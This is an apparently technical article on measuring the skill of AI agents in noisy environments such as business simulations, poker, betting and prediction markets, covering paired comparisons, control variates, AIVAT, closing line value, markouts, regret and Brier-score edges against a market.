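*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports results from September 2026 for a more recent generation of models. It simulates eight companies that compete for the same customers over 500 days. Once a week, each agent can change its prices, stock targets and budgets, invest in new products or capacity, and bid for large orders. Some investments take months to pay off. An agent's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus the company's starting value of $516,000.

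Each agent ran 24 companies. GPT-6 Astra made an average profit of $116,940, GPT-5.6 Sol made $98,440 and Qwen 3.8 Max made $8,040. A rule-based agent, which Yan and colleagues had tuned beforehand, lost $47,300 on average but beat the other five models. Doubao Seed 1.8 came last, with an average loss of $434,880 and nine bankruptcies.

These profits don't show that the newer models could succeed in a real market. The simulated customers follow programmed rules, and Yan and colleagues have not tested whether the rankings hold under different patterns of demand or delay. But unlike a real market, a simulator lets an evaluator control the luck.

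### Giving every agent the same luck

As with shared benchmark tasks, giving two agents the same random events removes much of the luck from the comparison. The variance of the difference is

*variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B*

Suppose two contract agents each buy ten contracts a day, and nine of the ten are the same. The nine shared results cancel, so only one contract per agent contributes to the difference in their profits. The standard deviation of the daily difference falls from about $2.24 to $0.71, and detecting a given gap in daily profit takes a tenth as many days. *KellyBench* could have used pairing in its tests by comparing the models matchday by matchday. Pairing doesn't help measure how good either agent is on its own, because a season that was unlucky for both still makes both look worse than they are.

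*CEO Arena* also keeps the competitors the same in its paired comparisons. Yan and colleagues ran nine line-ups of companies, each under three random seeds. One line-up contained all eight models, and in each of the other eight, the rule-based agent replaced a different model. This let them compare each model with the rule-based agent in the same company, under the same seed and against the same seven rivals.

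Sol comes first on this measure, earning $131,550 more than the rule-based agent would have in its place, compared with $116,360 more for Astra. This comparison covers only one line-up per model, whereas the average score covers eight, and three seeds are too few to settle the order of two such close results. The two models differed more clearly in their effect on rivals. Replacing the rule-based agent with Astra raised the combined score of all eight companies by $466,680 on average, while replacing it with Sol lowered the total by $89,660. An agent's profit therefore depends partly on which rivals it meets, so a fair comparison needs every agent to face the same mix.

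A shared seed doesn't make a run repeatable, because the models behave differently each time and their rivals respond to those differences. Yan and colleagues ran all nine line-ups three times under one seed. Sol's average score was $87,210 the first time, $17,000 the second and $66,980 the third. Qwen lost money the first and third times and made money the second.

Each model was also assigned the same company throughout, and some of the random events depended on the company. Comparing a model with its rule-based replacement removes any resulting advantage or disadvantage, but the average scores still include it. An evaluator could remove it from the averages by rotating the agents so that each one runs every company once over eight rounds. Poker researchers routinely do the equivalent by having two players swap positions after every hand.

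### Subtracting luck with control variates

Pairing compares agents with each other. A control variate reduces the luck in the score of a single agent, using some other quantity that varies with the score and has a known average. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the general form:

*adjusted score = score − c × (w − average of w)*

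In poker, *w* might be the strength of the cards a player receives. The rules fix its average, so a player who got better cards than average has some winnings deducted, and a player who got worse cards has some added back. The deductions and additions average zero, so the adjusted score has the same expected value as the original. With the best choice of *c*, its variance is

*(1 − correlation²) × original variance*

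A correlation of 0.8 between *w* and the score removes 64% of the variance. For the contract agent, that would reduce the 3,850 contracts to about 1,390.

It is hard to find a quantity whose average is known. For the contract agent, using the payout itself would remove all the luck, but only if the evaluator already knew the average payout, and therefore what the contracts were worth. If that average were $0.52, subtracting (payout − $0.52) from the profit would leave exactly $0.02 every time. Any error in the assumed average would shift the score by the same amount, however many contracts the agent bought.

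### AIVAT in poker

In poker, the probabilities of the cards are known exactly. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) uses these probabilities to correct a player's results for both the cards and the player's own random choices. Good players randomise, for example by bluffing with some hands only part of the time, so their results depend partly on these choices.

The evaluator starts with a value function, a formula that estimates how many chips the player will win from any position. Suppose one card is still to come, and 11 of the 44 unseen cards would help the player. The estimate is +60 chips if one of them arrives and −20 otherwise, which averages to zero. A helpful card arrives, so the evaluator deducts 60 chips from the player's result for the good luck.

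The player's strategy now is to bet half the time, which the value function puts at 66 chips, and to check (pass without betting) the other half, at 54. The average is 60. The player bets, so the evaluator deducts another 6. If the player goes on to win 70 chips, the adjusted result is

*70 − 60 − 6 = 4 chips*

AIVAT also replaces the single observed result with an average over all the hands the player could have held, weighted by how likely the player was to hold each one and play it that way. This works because the opponent can't see the player's cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were. It makes the card and betting corrections over the same hands.

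Each correction averages to zero even if the value function is wrong, because the evaluator knows the probabilities of the cards and of the player's actions. A poor value function leaves more noise in the score but does not bias it.

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em between copies of the same program. The standard deviation of the result was 25.96 chips per hand without any correction, 21.29 after correcting only for the cards, and 8.10 with AIVAT. AIVAT therefore cut the standard deviation by just under 69%, so an evaluator needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. The reduction was almost the same against a much stronger opponent. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the method worked even better for DeepStack, another poker program.

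Correcting a score with AIVAT can turn a measured loss into a gain. The poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against human professionals and lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand, with a standard error of 88. After the correction, the result was a gain of 48 thousandths per hand with a standard error of 25, which is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Reaching that standard error without AIVAT would have taken about 124,000 hands.

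Much of this depends on knowing the player's strategy. Kim and Sandholm did not have Pluribus's action probabilities, and when they applied an older method that corrects only for the cards, the standard error fell only from 88 to 85. An evaluator of a language-model agent would usually have to estimate the probabilities by asking the agent for the same decision many times. The designers of a business simulator at least know the odds of every random event, while nobody knows the odds that govern a stock price.

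Kim and Sandholm also show how the method can be abused. They fitted the value function to the Pluribus hands after seeing the results, which made all 14 players appear to win more than two big blinds per hand. That is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. By fitting the function differently, they could make any chosen player appear to have won or lost on the same hands. An evaluator therefore has to choose the value function before seeing the data.

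They also propose giving less weight to hands for which the value function is uncertain. In their experiment, this cut the number of hands needed by about 27% compared with the raw results, and by 43% compared with an unweighted version that was noisier than the raw results.

### Rare large losses

None of these methods reliably reveals a large loss that hasn't happened yet. Suppose another agent sells contracts on unlikely events for $0.01 each. It keeps the cent if the event doesn't happen and loses $0.99 if it does. After 100 sales on unrelated events without a loss, it has made $1.00. Its measured standard deviation is zero, so its Sharpe ratio (average return divided by standard deviation, a common adjustment for risk) is infinite.

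If the true chance of each event is 2%, the agent loses a cent per contract on average, yet it has a 13% chance of making 100 sales without a loss. A manager who tried out eight such agents would expect about one of them to do so.

To see how much a clean record proves, let *p* be the chance of a loss on each of *n* independent decisions. The chance of no losses at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest loss rate that the record can't rule out with 95% confidence:

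*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 sales without a loss, the loss rate could still be 3%, and the agent could be losing two cents per contract on average. It breaks even at a loss rate of 1%, so it needs about 300 sales without a loss before the evaluator can rule out an unprofitable strategy. If one loss occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

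The exact formula is better for small samples. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 avoided ruin in all five of their *KellyBench* runs, which is compatible with a ruin rate of up to 45% per season. Astra ran 24 companies in *CEO Arena* without a bankruptcy, which is compatible with a bankruptcy rate of up to 12%. Both upper bounds are too low, because the football runs shared a season and the companies shared three seeds. Similarly, if all 100 of the seller's contracts had depended on the same hurricane, its clean record would have been only as informative as the result of one decision.

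The bound covers only how often losses happen. An evaluator can often measure their size separately by recording the largest share of its wealth that the agent could lose at any moment. In *KellyBench*, one Kimi K2.5 agent wrote a correct function for limiting its stakes but never used it. Its season ended with an accidental bet of about £114,000, 98% of its remaining money, on Burnley against Luton. An automatic check on stakes would have caught the bet before kick-off.

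## Measuring each decision against a reference value

The contract agent's profit takes 475 days to measure because thousands of contracts have to settle first. A contract's market price can often provide a good estimate of its value much sooner. If the agent paid $0.50 and the contract trades at $0.55 a week later, the purchase was probably a good one, even if the event never happens.

The reference gap measures this as the reference value of what the agent obtained minus what it paid, so a positive gap is good. Here the gap is $0.05.

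### The procedure

To score an agent this way, the evaluator should:

1. Record each action and the price at which it took effect, including fees.
2. Decide, before seeing any results, which price will serve as the reference and when to read it.
3. Subtract the price paid from the reference value. For a sale, subtract the reference value from the price received.
4. Average the gaps over all the agent's actions.
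5. Report the standard error with the average.

Suppose the evaluator chooses the market's midpoint, halfway between the highest price a buyer is offering and the lowest price a seller will accept, seven days after each purchase. Four of the agent's contracts might look like this:

| Contract | Price paid | Midpoint after seven days | Reference gap | Final profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | $0.50 | $0.55 | +$0.05 | −$0.50 |
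| B | $0.50 | $0.47 | −$0.03 | +$0.50 |
| C | $0.50 | $0.58 | +$0.08 | +$0.50 |
| D | $0.50 | $0.48 | −$0.02 | −$0.50 |

The average profit is zero and the average gap is two cents. Four contracts are too few to prove anything by either measure, but the standard error is 29 cents for the profit and only 2.7 cents for the gap.

The second step matters because an evaluator with prices from a day, a week and a month after each purchase could report whichever made the agent look best. Leaving out bad trades would do even more damage. *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency trading, limits most of its profit estimates to trades that appear to have made money. That may suit a study of profitable trades, but it would invalidate a test of skill. If an unskilled agent's gaps averaged zero with a standard deviation of $0.05, its positive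 gaps alone would average about $0.04, twice the good agent's edge.

Some bettors count how often they beat the reference instead of averaging the gaps, and Matter of Stats' *Do You Have Closing Line Value?* recommends this count over profit. But counting applies another pass/fail cut-off, which ignores the size of each gap. If the good agent's gaps are normally distributed with a mean of $0.02 and a standard deviation of $0.05, about 66% are positive, and the evaluator needs 62 contracts to distinguish that rate from 50%, compared with 39 when averaging the gaps.

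### Why the gap can replace the profit

The figure of 39 depends on an assumption about the payout:

*payout = reference value + luck*

Subtracting the price from both sides gives

*profit = reference gap + luck*

Luck here means whatever happens after the evaluator reads the reference value. If neither the price nor the agent's choice of contracts predicts this luck, it averages to zero over the agent's purchases in the long run. The average gap then equals the average profit, so the evaluator only needs to measure the gap.

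Almost all of the variance disappears with it. The payout on a contract worth $0.52 has a variance of 0.52 × 0.48, or 0.2496. If the midpoint after seven days is a well-calibrated forecast and the gaps have a standard deviation of $0.05, the gaps contribute 0.0025 of this and later luck contributes the other 0.2471, or 99%. With the same one-sided test as before, the evaluator needs

*(2.48 × $0.05 / $0.02)² = 6.2² ≈ 39 contracts*

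instead of 3,850. The agent buys 39 contracts in four days, and the evaluator reads the last reference on day 11.

The gaps on different contracts may be correlated, just as profits can be. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 for any two contracts bought on the same day. Ten purchases in a day then give only as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6, independent ones. The evaluator needs about 109 contracts, bought over 11 days, and gets the answer on day 18. To account for the correlation, the evaluator can average the gaps for each day and base the standard error on the spread of those daily averages, although 11 days would give only a rough estimate of that spread.

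Random error in the reference also makes the evaluation take longer but doesn't invalidate the result. The benchmark *Foresight Arena* uses midpoints from the prediction market Polymarket. These can be noisy when few people are trading, so the benchmark selects markets by volume. If such noise had a standard deviation of $0.05 and were unrelated to the agent's choices, it would double the variance of the gaps and therefore the number of contracts needed.

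A systematic error is much worse. If the reference is two cents too high on the contracts the agent picks, an unskilled agent will look exactly like the good one, however many contracts it buys. AIVAT, the poker method, doesn't have this weakness, because it starts from actual winnings. The reference gap leaves out winnings, so nothing in the calculation corrects a bad reference.

### Closing line value

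Sports bettors call their version of the reference gap "closing line value". The closing line, or closing price, is the last odds offered before a match starts. By then, bookmakers have had time to respond to injuries, team news and other people's bets.

Decimal odds give the total payout per dollar staked, so a winning $1 bet at odds of 2.10 returns $2.10, including the stake. Buchdahl, in *Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl*, divides the odds the bettor took by the closing odds, after removing the bookmaker's margin. As a percentage,

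*closing line value = odds taken / fair closing odds − 1*

A bettor who took odds of 2.10 on a team whose fair closing odds were 2.00 has a closing line value of 5%. The contract agent buys at odds of 1 / 0.50, or 2.00, when the fair odds are 1 / 0.52, or about 1.92. Its closing line value is 4%, the same as two cents on a 50-cent stake.

Buchdahl estimates that a bettor with a 5% edge at roughly even odds might need several thousand bets to rule out chance using profits, but perhaps as few as 50 using closing line value. This is because profits have a standard deviation of about 1.00 per dollar staked, compared with about 0.1 for closing line value.

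A power calculation supports his sample sizes. At a 1% two-sided significance level and 80% power, detecting a 5% edge takes about 4,700 bets using profits and 47 using closing line value. The one-sided 5% test used for the contract agent would need about 2,500 and 25. Both tests need 100 times as many bets with profits because the standard deviation of profits is ten times that of closing line value, and the required sample size grows with the square of the standard deviation.

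In one of his examples, he examined 952 bets that appeared to have positive expected value. The bookmaker's price shortened or didn't move before the match in 756 of them, and he calculated that 65 bets would have been enough to rule out chance. This result is weaker than it looks because he counted unchanged prices as successes, and a bookmaker can shorten a price even if the bet was unprofitable at the original price.

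The better evidence comes from comparing expected profit with actual profit. Over nearly 20,000 of Buchdahl's own bets, the odds implied a return of 4.0% and the actual return was 3.4%. Networked's *A view from the Pinnacle* tested odds from Pinnacle, a bookmaker with a reputation for accuracy, by using them to find good prices at other bookmakers. Odds collected a day or so before each match implied a 3.8% return on 31,247 bets, and the bets would have made 3.6%. Closing odds did less well from the 2023–24 season onward, when they implied a 4.2% return on 6,806 bets that would have made 1.9%. The standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points even if every bet were at even money, so the shortfall could still be luck.

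Closing line value can't detect every kind of skill. Buchdahl points out that bettors with an original forecasting model may know something the closing price doesn't reflect, so their bets make money without the price moving towards them. Closing line value also wouldn't measure skill in *KellyBench*, because the agents placed their bets at closing odds and the comparison would show only the bookmaker's margin.

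### Removing the bookmaker's margin

A bookmaker's odds imply probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The excess is the bookmaker's margin, and closing line value is misleading unless the margin is removed.

Whelan showed this in *The Truth about Closing Line Value* using 3,670 professional basketball games. He collected American bookmakers' odds at several times in the day before each game and compared them with the median closing odds, without removing the bookmakers' margin from the closing odds. He then sorted the bets into ten equal groups by how much they beat the closing odds. The second-best group beat them by 5% on average but made a profit of only 0.2%, and three of the five groups that beat the closing odds made no profit.

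Whelan concludes that the usual advice about closing line value is largely wrong, but his numbers are good evidence for the version of that advice that removes the bookmaker's margin from the closing odds. Bets on these games lost about 4.5% on average, so a dollar staked at closing odds was worth about $0.955. Beating those odds by 5% raises this to 1.05 × $0.955, or about $1.003, which is an expected profit of 0.3%, close to the 0.2% he found.

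The simplest way to remove the margin is to shrink all the probabilities in proportion:

*fair probability = (1 / odds) / (sum of 1 / odds over all outcomes)*

In an example from the golf analysis site Data Golf, two golfers in a contest have implied probabilities of 55% and 47%. These add up to 102%, so dividing each by 1.02 gives fair probabilities of 53.9% and 46.1%. For a contest between three golfers, the bookmaker DraftKings offered closing odds of 3.25, 2.35 and 2.80. These imply probabilities of 30.8%, 42.6% and 35.7%, which total 109%, so the first golfer's fair probability is 28.2%. Another bookmaker was offering 3.75 on him. Taking DraftKings' odds as the reference, that bet had an expected return of 0.282 × 3.75 − 1, or about 6%.

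Proportional shrinking assumes that every bet at a bookmaker is equally bad value, but bets on unlikely winners tend to lose more per dollar. This is called the favourite–longshot bias. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) compares several ways to correct for it, using 90,014 football matches and five bookmakers. The power method raises every implied probability to the same power, chosen so that the results add up to 100%. The paper's own method lowers each probability by the same number of standard errors, on the assumption that bookmakers want to be equally confident of a profit on every outcome.

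For a favourite at 1.25 and a longshot at 4.00, the methods give these probabilities:

| | Favourite | Longshot | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before removing the margin | 80.0% | 25.0% | 105.0% |
| Proportional | 76.2% | 23.8% | 100.0% |
| Power | 78.2% | 21.8% | 100.0% |
| Equal standard errors | 78.3% | 21.7% | 100.0% |

The choice of method can change whether a bet's closing line value is positive or negative. An agent that had backed the longshot earlier at 4.40 would have a closing line value of +4.8% by the proportional method and −4.2% by the power method.

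Goto and colleagues found that the proportional method was the least accurate for all five bookmakers, though the differences in average accuracy were small. But the total number of draws it predicted didn't differ significantly from the actual number, while the methods that correct for longshots tended to predict too few. An evaluator whose agent backs many longshots or draws should calculate the average gap by at least two methods and be wary of any edge that appears under only one.

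A different market on the same match can also provide a reference value. Hegarty and Whelan found a strong favourite–longshot bias in European football odds on a home win, draw or away win. For the same matches, they found that the Asian handicap market, in which one team starts with a notional lead in goals, gave efficient forecasts.

An evaluator can check the method on past results by simulating a bet on every outcome at the margin-free odds, which should break even. Data Golf's simulated bets returned −0.01% at Pinnacle and −0.34% at DraftKings. This test only checks whether the margin was removed correctly. Data Golf then used each bookmaker's closing odds to pick bets at other bookmakers with an expected return above 2%. The bets picked using Pinnacle's odds had an expected return of 4.5% and returned 3.7%. Those picked using DraftKings' odds had an expected return of 5.6% but lost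 4.1%, so of the two, only Pinnacle's odds would have been a safe reference for these bets.

### Prices shortly after a trade

Financial traders call the equivalent measure a markout. For a purchase, it is the midpoint price a fixed time after the trade, minus the price paid. For a sale, it is the price received minus the later midpoint. If an agent buys a share at $10.02 and the midpoint is $10.05 a minute later, the one-minute markout is three cents.

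US regulators use the same comparison to monitor the firms that execute orders. *NMS security designation and definitions*, a federal regulation in the continuously updated online eCFR, defines "average realized spread" as double the difference between the execution price and a later midpoint. For a customer's purchase, this is 2 × ($10.02 − $10.05), or −$0.06. The spread is measured from the other side of the trade, so the customer's reference gap is minus half the realized spread.

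Definitions vary, and some leave out part of the cost. *Public Trader Identity* (2026) measures how far the midpoint moves between the moment before a trade and ten seconds after it, which shows whether traders anticipate price changes. But a trader who buys immediately pays more than the midpoint, so an agent could score well on this measure and still lose money. An evaluator scoring decision quality has to start from the price the agent paid.

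The same study also subtracts the average markout of other traders in the same coin during the same minute. This removes price movements that affected everyone, so an agent that bought during a general rise would get no credit for the rise itself.

Agents that offer prices to others and wait need a benchmark other than zero. Suppose an agent offers to buy at the best available price, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices is one tick, the smallest price step the exchange allows. If someone sells to it and nothing else changes, the agent has bought half a tick below the midpoint. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore puts the expected markout in a stable market at about half a tick. A lower figure means prices tend to fall just after the agent buys or rise just after it sells. Traders call this adverse selection, because the people who accept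 the agent's offers often know something it doesn't.

### When to read the reference

If the evaluator reads the reference price too early, it may not yet reflect what the agent knew. If the evaluator waits too long, unrelated events move the price and luck affects the measurement again. In the extreme case of waiting too long, the last price of a prediction-market contract before it resolves is often close to $1 or $0, so it is almost the same as the outcome.

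Suppose the market corrects only a quarter of its two-cent error in the first day and the rest within a week, while other news keeps moving the price until the contract settles. The contract agent's results might then be:

| Reference read | Average gap | Standard deviation | Contracts needed | Answer on day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| After 1 day | $0.005 | $0.02 | 99 | 11 |
| After 7 days | $0.02 | $0.05 | 39 | 11 |
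| After 60 days | $0.02 | $0.20 | 615 | 122 |
| At settlement, after 90 days | $0.02 | $0.50 | 3,850 | 475 |

The one-day reading takes as long as the seven-day reading and understates the edge by three-quarters. The agent's own order may also distort an early price. If a large purchase pushes the price up for an hour, a reading within that hour will show a gain that the agent couldn't have realised by selling.

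The evaluator can choose the delay by calculating the average gap at several delays on past trades and finding where it stops changing. *Just-in-Time Resale* did this for two trading firms that buy cryptocurrency on one exchange and, it assumes, sell it on another. Estimated profit rose between one and five seconds after the trade, but compared with its value at five seconds, it was only 1.2% higher at ten seconds and 5.0% higher at thirty. The study used a five-second delay. For this comparison, it included the same trades at every delay, even the losing ones, because keeping only the profitable ones would have changed the sample each time.

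Other markets settle even faster. In *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026), the price finished moving within a second of each trade and didn't reverse over the next 29 seconds. The lack of a reversal suggests that the other side of the trade had real information and that the price move wasn't just temporary. In that market, a reference price taken one second after the trade would give much the same average as one taken after thirty seconds, with less noise.

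In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined the realised spread using a single midpoint, taken five minutes after execution. eCFR's *Disclosure of order execution information* now requires detailed monthly reports to give the spread at 50 milliseconds, one second, 15 seconds, one minute and five minutes. Reporting several delays is also good practice in agent evaluations, provided the evaluator names one in advance as the main result.

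In sport, the start of the match is a natural time to take the reference value, because most of the information has arrived and most of the luck is still to come. Miller and Rapach (2013), in *An intra-week efficiency analysis of bookie-quoted NFL betting lines in NYC*, found that American football odds became more informative during the week before a game. An earlier study, *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* (2012), found no significant difference between opening and closing odds, but it had little chance of detecting one because the odds moved by two points or more in only about 10% of its games.

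A later price isn't always a better reference, even before the match. Moskowitz's *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting* found that some price movements between opening and closing were overreactions, which the game results then reversed. An agent that bought early in such movements would have a good average gap between its price and the closing price, but no profit.

When a contract settles before the evaluator reads the reference, the payout should serve as the reference value. Dropping these contracts would bias the score, because they would mostly be winners. A contract on whether something will happen by December can pay out as soon as it happens but usually can't fail until December. Similarly, the US rules use the final midpoint for trades made so late in the day that the market closes before the interval is up.

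### Chess engines and exact solutions

Reference values also exist outside markets. A chess engine, for example, can estimate the value of a position in pawns. If the best move would leave a player 0.8 pawns ahead and the player chooses one that leaves a lead of 0.3, the loss is 0.5 pawns, or 50 centipawns. Averaging this loss over all of a player's moves gives a score based on dozens of decisions per game rather than a single win, draw or loss.

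This loss is a form of regret:

*regret = value of the best available action − value of the action taken*

Regret is never negative, and lower is better. It counts missed opportunities, which the reference gap ignores. If the contract agent buys a contract with an expected profit of two cents when it could have bought one with an expected profit of five cents, its reference gap is +$0.02 and its regret is $0.03. If an agent buys nothing, it has no reference gap to average, but its regret can still be measured.

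A difference of half a pawn matters in an even position but hardly at all when a player is a queen ahead, so converting engine evaluations to winning probabilities usually gives a fairer average. Engine evaluations also assume strong play from both sides, so a risky move that would beat a weak opponent nine times out of ten may count as a mistake. Poker solvers have the same limitation because they value each action as if everyone then follows a near-optimal strategy. An agent that chooses its moves with the same engine used to evaluate them will automatically score almost perfectly.

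In a simulation, the evaluator can sometimes calculate the best action exactly. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) gave language models simulated decisions about laboratory samples. The model receives one to five noisy measurements and decides whether to accept the sample, reject it or keep working on it. Accepting a good sample earns 1, accepting a bad one loses 1 and rejecting one earns 0, before a very small deduction for labour.

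Each sample has 42 equally likely hidden states. The researchers know how noisy the measurements are, so they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability that a sample is good. If that probability is 70%, accepting the sample is worth 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. A model that rejects it has a regret of 0.4, even if the sample later turns out to be bad.

The best action here is judged only on the evidence available to the model, so a perfect decision-maker would have zero regret. The informed policy in *FinalityBench* is a stricter standard, because even an agent that uses the records as well as possible will usually have some loss against it.

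On 1,200 decisions with no time limit, Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average regret of 0.268 when it answered immediately and 0.057 when it reasoned first. Regret also helped locate the problem, since 0.189 of the 0.268 came from cases in which the model asked to continue when accepting was best. Reasoning first cut this part to 0.043. The model had to work out from the schedule that no time was left for more work, and it often failed to do so without reasoning.

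Barazandeh and colleagues then added deadlines. If an answer arrives late, the system rejects the sample. Haiku tended to take longer on decisions where its answer mattered more. At a deadline of 2.1 seconds, 45% of its reasoned answers arrived in time. These were worth only 0.051 more than rejection on average, while the late ones would have been worth 0.251 more.

An evaluator who measured quality and speed separately would overestimate the gain. Multiplying the average value of all the answers, 0.161, by the share that arrived on time predicts a gain of 0.073 per decision, but the actual gain was 0.023. Comparing similar cases reduced the error, but the prediction was still about twice the actual gain. Stronger models can lose even more. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5's answers were worth 0.454 on average with no deadline and 0.047 with a deadline of 2.1 seconds. Prices can also move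 while a slow trading agent thinks, so the evaluator should record the price when the order executes, not when the agent starts considering the trade.

### What a reference costs

| Reference | Where it exists | Main cost | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing odds | Popular sports | Collecting odds and removing the margin | Until the event starts |
| Price after a trade | Markets with frequent trading | Price data at the right resolution | Less than a second to several days |
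| Engine or solver evaluation | Chess, poker and some other games | Computing time for every decision | None beyond the calculation |
| Exact best action | Simulations with fully specified odds | Building the simulation | None beyond the calculation |

Market data is often easy to get. *Just-in-Time Resale* used second-by-second prices from a cryptocurrency exchange's historical data repository. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) used closing odds for 479,440 football games, and the average odds across bookmakers closely predicted how often the selected bets won. Closing odds were easy to find online, but the researchers found no source for how the odds had moved before each game. An evaluator who wants a reference from another moment may have to start recording prices before the agent starts trading.

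Exact solutions take little work per decision once the simulation exists, but they cover only the situations the designer has modelled. Barazandeh and colleagues note that where an exact method is available, it can make the decision itself, so no language model is needed. Tests with exact solutions are useful for finding out how a model reasons and how quickly, but a good score in a simulated laboratory doesn't establish that the model would do well in a real one.

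Many business decisions have none of these references. If an agent raises a subscription's price from $20 to $25, no market quotes the value of that decision a week later, and no engine can calculate how many customers would have stayed at $20.

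## Scoring forecasts relative to a market or crowd

Some agents state probabilities without trading. Because they have no purchase price, the evaluator can't compute a reference gap and has to wait to see whether each event happens. A market price or crowd forecast made at the same time as the agent's forecast is still useful because it shows how hard the question was.

### The Brier score

Evaluators usually score a probability forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). They average this over all the agent's forecasts, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. An agent that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

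An agent can't improve its expected Brier score by misstating its beliefs. If the event has probability *q* and the agent states *p*, the expected score is

*q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)*

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The agent therefore gets its best average score by stating the probability it believes. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

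For an event with a 70% chance, the expected squared error is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%, so forecasting the true probability gives the lowest error. This isn't true of the absolute error, which is expected to be 0.42 for a forecast of 70% but 0.30 for 100%, so scoring by it would reward overconfidence.

Under a proper scoring rule, an agent maximizes its expected score by reporting its true beliefs, but this may not maximize its chance of ranking first. If a tournament rewards only the winner, an agent may gain from exaggerating its forecasts, because a lucky extreme forecaster can finish ahead of every honest one.

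### Uncertainty, calibration error and resolution

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

*Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution*

To compute them, the evaluator groups the forecasts by stated probability. Uncertainty is the overall share of events that happened, multiplied by the share that didn't. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share. (It has nothing to do with whether a question has resolved.)

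For example, an agent might give ten events an 80% chance, of which seven happen, and ten others a 20% chance, of which three happen. Half of the events happened, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The share that happened in each group is 10 percentage points from the forecast, so calibration error is 0.1², or 0.01. Each share is also 20 points from the overall 50%, so resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. The Brier score is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.04, or 0.22.

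Calibration error and poor resolution need different remedies. Changing the agent's 80% forecasts to 70% and its 20% forecasts to 30% would remove the calibration error and lower the score to 0.21, without any new knowledge about the events. Improving resolution requires distinguishing better between likely and unlikely events, which usually takes better information or reasoning.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and it can outweigh the other two parts. A perfect forecaster of events with a 60% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.24. A mediocre forecaster that says 85% for events with a 95% chance has an expected score of 0.0575. The mediocre forecaster gets the better (lower) score because its questions are easier, so comparing the two scores shows almost nothing about which forecaster is better.

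### Subtracting the market's score

A market that priced the same questions faced the same difficulty, so the evaluator can subtract the agent's Brier score from the market's. For a market price *b* and an outcome *x*, the Brier edge is

*(b − x)² − (p − x)²*

A positive edge means the agent was more accurate than the market. If the market's probability is 60%, the agent's is 80% and the event happens, the edge is 0.16 − 0.04, or +0.12. If the event doesn't happen, the edge is 0.36 − 0.64, or −0.28.

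On average, the term *q* × (1 − *q*) appears in both scores and cancels, which leaves

*expected edge = (b − q)² − (p − q)²*

The score is still proper, because the agent's forecast does not affect the market's part of it. If the agent's forecast equals the true probability, its expected edge is (*b* − *p*)², the squared difference between its forecast and the market's. In the example, that is 0.2², or 0.04.

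The luck doesn't cancel. Multiplying out the squares gives *b*² − *p*² − 2*x*(*b* − *p*), in which only *x* is random, so the variance is

*4 × q × (1 − q) × (b − p)²*

In the example, the standard deviation is 0.16, four times the expected edge. An agent that copies the market price has zero edge on every question, so its standard deviation is also zero.

### Foresight Arena

*Foresight Arena* applied this score to five language models and a baseline that picked probabilities at random. From January to April 2026, each forecast about 350 Polymarket questions in 50 rounds. The models could look up market prices and search the web, and they submitted their forecasts in the last ten minutes before each deadline. Each agent submitted an encrypted commitment to its forecasts and revealed them after the deadline, so no agent could copy another. The score compared each agent's forecasts with the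 market's midpoint at the deadline.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Brier edge | Standard error | p-value | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1945 | +0.0049 | 0.0036 | 0.18 | 0.0107 | 0.0653 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1954 | +0.0041 | 0.0037 | 0.28 | 0.0123 | 0.0635 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.1960 | +0.0034 | 0.0035 | 0.33 | 0.0051 | 0.0587 |
| Market | 0.1995 | 0 | – | – | 0.0079 | 0.0581 |
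| Grok 4.1 | 0.2010 | −0.0015 | 0.0017 | 0.40 | 0.0086 | 0.0585 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.2072 | −0.0077 | 0.0038 | 0.05 | 0.0063 | 0.0477 |
| Random | 0.3384 | −0.1390 | 0.0192 | <0.001 | 0.0959 | 0.0091 |

The random baseline was 7.24 standard errors worse than the market, but no model was clearly better. Claude had the largest edge, +0.0049, and an agent with no edge would score at least that far above or below the market 18% of the time. GLM-4.7 was worse than the market by a margin that is significant at the usual threshold, but not after correcting for testing five models.

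Subtracting the market's Brier score from Claude's reduced the standard error from 0.0099 to 0.0036. Without the subtraction, matching that precision would take more than seven times as many rounds.

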